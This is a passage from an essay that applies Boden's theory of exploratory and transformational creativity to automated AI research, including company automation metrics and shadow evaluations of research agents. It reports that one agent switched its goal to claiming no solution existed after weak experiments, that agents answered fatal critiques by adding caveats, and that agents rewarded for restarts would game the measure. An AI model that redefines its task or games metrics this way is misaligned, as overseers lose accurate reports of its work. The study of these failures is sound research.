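Schapiro and colleagues try to measure depth directly. Their basic idea is that a rule is fundamental if many other rules depend on it. They build this up in a few steps:

1. Take the set of all possible ideas. A constraint is any subset of it, namely the ideas that satisfy the constraint.
2. Draw each constraint as a node. Draw an arrow from one constraint to another if everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The first is then a further restriction on the second and depends on it.
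3. A constraint with no arrow leading out of it is an axiom. All the others are rules.
4. The "transformative potential" of a constraint is the number of others that depend on it, directly or through a series of arrows.

The ten carbon skeletons used earlier make a convenient example. All of them obey the rule that carbon forms four bonds.

| Constraint | Skeletons that satisfy it | Constraints that depend on it |
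|---|---|---|
| Carbon forms four bonds | 10 | 3 |
| No branches | 6 | 1 |
| No rings | 5 | 1 |
| No rings and no branches | 4 | 0 |

Schapiro and colleagues prove that, if a space has any rules besides its axioms, the constraint with the greatest transformative potential is an axiom. The rule with the most dependents isn't an axiom, so it depends on another constraint. That constraint has at least one more dependent than the rule, because the rule and everything that depends on it also depend on that constraint. No rule has more dependents than the first one, so the other constraint must be an axiom.

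The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that changing any axiom matters more than changing any rule, because an axiom that nothing depends on scores zero. The result also follows almost directly from defining an axiom as something that depends on nothing else.

Relativity is one of their historical cases. Newtonian physics had the axiom that space and time are absolute, and momentum was mass times velocity, p = mv. Einstein's new axioms were that the speed of light is constant and that the laws of physics take the same form for all observers moving steadily. The formula for momentum then had to change to

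p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60% of the speed of light, the new formula gives 1.25 times the old value. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two formulas differ by about five parts in a billion. Einstein's change was so disruptive because it forced physicists to revise laws throughout mechanics, and the theory explains this well. But the theory measures only how many rules might have to change, not how much each would change.

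Boden's favourite example, Kekulé's ring, scores surprisingly low on this measure. In the table, the "no rings" rule has one dependent, while the axiom about four bonds has three. Kekulé kept that axiom, and he needed a ring because he insisted on four bonds for each carbon atom. A full graph of the chemistry of 1865 would contain many more constraints, but the ban on rings would still depend on the rules of valence. So by this measure his change was fairly shallow, although it opened up an enormous number of new molecules. Boden's word "fundamental" covers both how much depends on a rule and how much the rule excludes, which are separate quantities.

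The score also depends on how the graph is drawn. Splitting one rule into three adds to the score of everything above it. Even the choice of axioms can be arbitrary. Schapiro and colleagues treat Euclid's statement about parallel lines as an axiom, and the statement that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees as a rule that depends on it. Given the rest of Euclid's geometry, each statement implies the other, so a mathematician could take the triangle statement as the axiom and derive the parallel one. This would swap their places in the graph without changing the geometry.

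Schapiro and colleagues accept that their scheme may suit mathematics and other formal subjects best. They also propose that a program could build the graph from a field's published literature. This might reduce the bias of a judge who already knows the result, if the program used only papers published before that result.

### Would judges agree?

All these repairs leave some decisions to human judgment, so it matters whether different people would decide the same way. No one seems to have published a study of whether independent judges agree when they sort results into Boden's three kinds.

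Existing disagreements suggest that exploration and transformation may be hard to tell apart. Luke and Cronin say that people disagree even about what counts as a creative product. They also disagree with Boden about Kekulé, the standard example of transformation. Shahhosseini and colleagues' verdict on Co-Scientist's phage-tail proposal is just as open to dispute. But these people used different definitions and described different spaces, so they might agree much more if they all started from the same written rules.

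A study could test whether exploration and transformation can be told apart by asking several experts to classify the same results independently. High agreement would not be enough, because judges can agree by chance. Two judges who each call 90% of results exploratory at random will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Since nearly all science is exploration, the researchers would have to correct for chance agreement or include plenty of disputed cases. They could also give half of the judges a narrow description of each conceptual space and the other half a broad one. The difference between the two groups' verdicts would show how much the classification depends on the description rather than on the discovery.

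## What the distinction can say about automated AI research

If AI systems could do AI research, each generation could help to build the next, and progress might become very fast. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that many forecasts of explosive progress depend on this. Boden's scheme seems to give a reason to expect a ceiling:

1. A new paradigm in AI would require transformational creativity.
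2. Discovery programs have so far only combined and explored.
3. Systems built in the same way will do the same.
4. Automated AI research will therefore refine the present paradigm and not replace it.

The present paradigm is to train large neural networks on huge amounts of data, making many small adjustments that reduce their errors. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it doesn't rule out very fast refinement of this paradigm. People could also replace the paradigm themselves, perhaps sooner than they otherwise would, because agents can test their ideas for them in days.

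### Does a new paradigm need a transformation?

Three papers that changed how people build AI systems make good test cases for the first premise.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs. In a contest with 1,000 categories, its five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, and other groups had already trained them on graphics chips. AlexNet combined convolutional networks and graphics chips with a very large set of labelled photographs and some recent training tricks. In Boden's terms this is combination, and it broke no rule of the field. Yet within a few years most researchers in computer vision had switched to deep networks.

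The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is harder to sort. Earlier translation systems mostly used recurrence, in which a network reads one word at a time and updates a running summary:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current word and hₜ is the summary so far. Each summary depends on the previous one, so a 100-word sentence takes 100 consecutive steps. Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and kept only attention, a mechanism that compares every word with every other. That takes 10,000 comparisons for 100 words, but a graphics chip can do them all at once.

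One judge could say that Vaswani and colleagues dropped a defining constraint, recurrence, as Schoenberg dropped the home key. Another could reply that recurrence was only a habit by then. Other researchers had added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, and two groups had already built translation systems without recurrence, both of which the transformer paper cites. In 2016, most experts would probably have doubted that a network made only of attention would work well, but few would have called it impossible, which favours classing the transformer as exploratory creativity.

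The third case is GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had nearly the same design as its predecessor but was far larger. Researchers normally trained a system separately for each task, but people could have GPT-3 attempt a new task by putting a few examples in its prompt. Making a model bigger is a clear case of exploration. Dropping the assumption that each task needs its own training looks more like transformation, although the predecessor had already done some tasks without such training.

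So the first premise is doubtful if "paradigm" covers changes of this size, because combination and exploration were enough for at least one of them and arguably for all three. A defender can say that all three belong to one paradigm, neural networks trained on data, and that replacing it would mean giving up something more fundamental. The premise is then nearly true by definition, but the conclusion is weaker, because the forecast would still count as correct if automated research produced something as important as the transformer.

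### How far the record supports a forecast

The second premise is mostly right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short", and most of the well-documented results are combinations or explorations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be an exception, but nobody can tell until mathematicians have a readable version.

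But a record like this is weak evidence about what programs could do, because people rarely transform their fields either. Suppose someone picked 20 discovery programs fairly and found that none had transformed its field. If each program had a 14% chance of doing so, this result would still occur about one time in 20, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Human scientists surely change the rules of their field in far fewer than 14% of their projects, so 20 failures can't show that programs are worse at it than people.

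Rare events also become likely with enough attempts. If each project has one chance in 10,000 of success, 10,000 independent projects have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. They can't be counted as 30,000 independent projects, because an agent at work is not a research project and agents that run on the same model are not independent, as the repeated inventions in the KOMBINE benchmark showed. Somebody would also have to recognize the important result among all the others.

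The third premise depends on why earlier programs stayed within their rules. Some had no way to express anything outside them. Adam could not express that a gene controls an enzyme, and HR could build only the concepts its production rules allowed. Language models have largely removed this limit, so assuming it will hold for future systems would be a mistake. Broad knowledge also gives a model more examples of how people in other fields changed their assumptions.

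Two other causes remain. People still choose most of the questions, and many systems, including some that rewrite their own code, use a fixed scorer to select which results to keep.

In a small test of self-improvement, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of some failed research runs and asked it to improve the scaffold, the software that organises an agent's work. The model made broad changes based on a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems. Lenat had to remove EURISKO's bad heuristics for much the same reason. One attempt doesn't establish a general weakness, but it suggests that being able to rewrite everything is of limited use to a system that can't tell which changes helped.

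The third premise is therefore unproven. It is most plausible for systems that optimise a fixed score and least plausible for systems that can choose their own questions and standards.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of their research AI does. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

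The same post divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted the text that its agents produced into these phases and found that high-level planning was a minimal share. The share of text is a poor measure of influence, because a decision may take ten words and the code that carries it out ten thousand. Kekulé's decision to try a ring, for example, would have been a tiny part of his written output. The post provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

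The agents also need help with the work they are given. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. If a researcher spends a fifth of the week choosing directions and judging results, and agents make everything else instant, the work can go at most five times faster.

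Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure in September, the R&D Automation Index. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. According to Mint, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

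Anthropic produced this figure from its own records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the result, and its models may reflect its own idea of what counts as leading. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company to check measures like this one.

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

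METR's evaluators saw confidential evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. AP (2026) reported the same day that an independent monitoring group, presumably METR, had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

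None of these figures measures transformation. Anthropic could double its speed just by refining existing methods. "Leads" describes how much supervision a task needs, and a person has normally chosen the task. Even reaching AL5 would not show that a system was capable of transformation. According to Mint, a system at that level would identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. The problem could be a minor fault in some training code. A closely supervised system at AL3, on the other hand, might suggest dropping an assumption that everyone else had taken for granted.

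Benchmarks of research skill also don't measure whether a system produces new ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful, but even doing it perfectly adds no new ideas.

### Agents given unpublished research questions

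Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing original research. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments.

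The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's members. Nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so a lack of initial ideas was not the main problem. The agents rejected these hypotheses after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and, with most of its time left, decided to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

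This agent faced what Wiggins called uninspiration, a search that finds nothing valuable. It could have improved its search or questioned its assumptions about what a detector must look like. Instead, it changed its goal from finding a detector to proving that none existed. The agents could have started again with a fresh copy that had no information about the failed approaches, but they rarely used copies for this. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their instructions may have encouraged the negative result, because the agent had to submit a paper.

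This bears only indirectly on transformation. The human authors had answered ordinary conference questions without founding a new paradigm, so the agents failed at work that probably needed only good exploration. But scientists often come to question a rule after recognising that a whole approach has failed, and the agents were bad at recognising such failures.

The sample is also tiny, with only two research questions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar faults, but it reused one of those questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some leading members of the project disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models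 since. Although the results are good evidence about what mid-2026 agents did with two questions, they are weak evidence about what agents will do in 2028.

### Is judging ideas still harder than having them?

In 1998 Boden predicted that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. A program that changes its conceptual space may produce things that are new but worthless, so it needs a way to detect this and undo the change. Its old standards may not be enough, because ideas in the new space will have to be evaluated in partly different ways. A programmer can supply the new standards only if someone can state them.

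The standards in much of AI research are unusually easy to state. A program can measure how fast a model trains or how many test questions it gets right. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments of this kind in which agents beat a human baseline, including a search for faster ways to train a small language model.

These scorers measure results, whatever method produced them. AlexNet and the transformer both did well on tests that already existed. An agent could replace the transformer with something quite different and show its value on existing tests too, so automatic scoring does not always confine a system to the present paradigm.

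A benchmark score can miss what is valuable about a new idea. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few examples in its prompt, while the best specially trained system scored 89.0. But GPT-3 didn't need to be trained again for each task, an advantage the score didn't measure.

A test that uses little compute can also miss an advantage that appears only at a larger scale. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that an older recurrent design predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later words less well. An automated search that tested designs on short passages could have rejected the transformer.

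Open-ended questions have no such scorer, so Kirgis and colleagues had their agents use AI reviewers. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents were apparently better at recognizing a bad paper than at writing a good one, which seems at first to reverse Boden's prediction. Kirgis and colleagues call this difference a generator-verifier gap and suggest that a reliable reviewer could be used to train better researchers.

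But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, since both papers were bad. Researchers could test whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones by giving it a mixture of both, including the human authors' own. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Even the stricter reviews listed fatal problems among minor ones, and the agents responded to both kinds of problem by adding caveats.

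Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

Boden's prediction therefore holds less well for AI research than for art. Machines can easily score refinements and list many of the faults in a paper. No one has yet shown that they can judge which fault matters most, or whether an odd result deserves another month of work. An automated reviewer trained on past verdicts may be especially weak at judging ideas that break the rules behind those verdicts. Boden said that the ultimate vindication of AI creativity would be a program that persuaded people its ideas were valuable after those ideas had first perplexed or repelled them.

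### Testing a model that knows only the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would avoid some arguments about labels. Researchers would give a system only the knowledge available before 1915 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Nearly everyone agrees that the theory transformed physics, and researchers already know the right answer.

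The date makes an enormous difference, because Einstein published the theory in stages:

| Training text ends in | What the system could already read | What it would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Newton's gravity, Lorentz's local time, the mathematics of curved spaces, the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit | special relativity, then a new account of gravity |
| 1906 | the above, plus special relativity | that gravity can be treated as curved space and time, and the equations for it |
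| 1914 | the above, plus Einstein and Grossmann's 1913 theory of gravity as geometry | the correct equations |

In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann described gravity by the geometry of space and time, but their equations were wrong. A system that read their paper could search for better equations and check each set against Mercury's orbit, which turns about 43 seconds of arc more per century than Newton's theory predicts. That would be excellent exploration, but a test for transformation would have to limit the system to text written no later than 1906.

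Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a family of language models, Ranke-4B, on historical text that ends at fixed dates, one of them 1913. The models are mainly for studying the past. With four billion parameters and about 80 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training text, they are small by current standards. If one failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was not good enough at physics in general. Nobody appears to have run Hassabis's test with a model strong enough for a failure to be informative.

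A larger model would need more text, and the supply from before 1907 is limited. Later knowledge can also leak in. A scanned book may have a modern preface or the wrong date, and developers may use a present-day model to teach the model trained on old text how to answer questions. The person asking the questions can also give the answer away, for example by asking what a man in a falling lift would feel, which was one of Einstein's best ideas.

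A version for AI research would be easier to score. Researchers could train a model on text that ends in 2016, ask it for a better way to translate sentences, and then build what it proposes. The model wouldn't have to reinvent the transformer, because a different design that worked as well would be just as impressive. A shadow evaluation is similar, except that the cut-off is the present day. Nobody knows beforehand which unpublished papers will change the field, so researchers would have to run many of these evaluations and wait to see which papers mattered.

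### Signs a forecaster could use

Forecasters can ask about observable events without deciding whether a system has "transformed" anything. The most useful events to ask about involve abilities that current measures don't cover.

| Sign | What to record |
|---|---|
| The system chooses the problem | Who first proposed the question behind each result that a laboratory adopts |
| It starts again | How often an agent abandons a whole approach after bad results, and whether the next one does better |
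| It breaks a stated assumption | Adopted results that violate a list of assumptions which experts wrote down beforehand |
| It changes the standard | New tests or goals that a system proposed and outside researchers took up |
| Other work depends on the idea | Later designs, by other groups, that would not work without it |
| It wins over sceptics | Ideas that experts first rejected and then accepted because of evidence the system produced |

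The first sign is still mostly absent at OpenAI, where people set the priorities, and Anthropic reports no work at AL5. Restarts were rare in the runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied. Nobody seems to publish regular counts of the other signs, though a laboratory could start counting them from the records it already keeps.

Counting dependent work follows an example that Boden took from architecture. A set of rules for Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses can generate all the ones he designed, as well as new ones in the same style. Under these rules, adding a balcony affects almost nothing else, but many later decisions depend on the fireplace. An AI idea is like the fireplace if other researchers have to redesign their systems around it. Dependent work is hard to fake, but it takes time to appear. In the summer of 2017, when the transformer was introduced, nobody could have counted the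 systems that would depend on it.

Restarts and broken assumptions would appear earlier, but they are easier to produce for show. An agent rewarded for them will restart needlessly and break sensible assumptions. Forecasters should therefore count only cases that led to a result people adopted, and the experts who list the assumptions should not work for the company being measured.

How much each sign should change a forecast depends on how surprising the sign would be if the predicted change were not coming. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that automated research will replace the present paradigm by 2035. She then learns that a system chose its own problem, dropped an assumption on the experts' list, and produced a design that three rival laboratories adopted. If she thinks this is four times as likely if the replacement is coming as if it isn't, her estimate should rise to about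 31%. Another forecaster who also started at 10% might think it only twice as likely and rise to about 18%, but the two would agree on what had happened.
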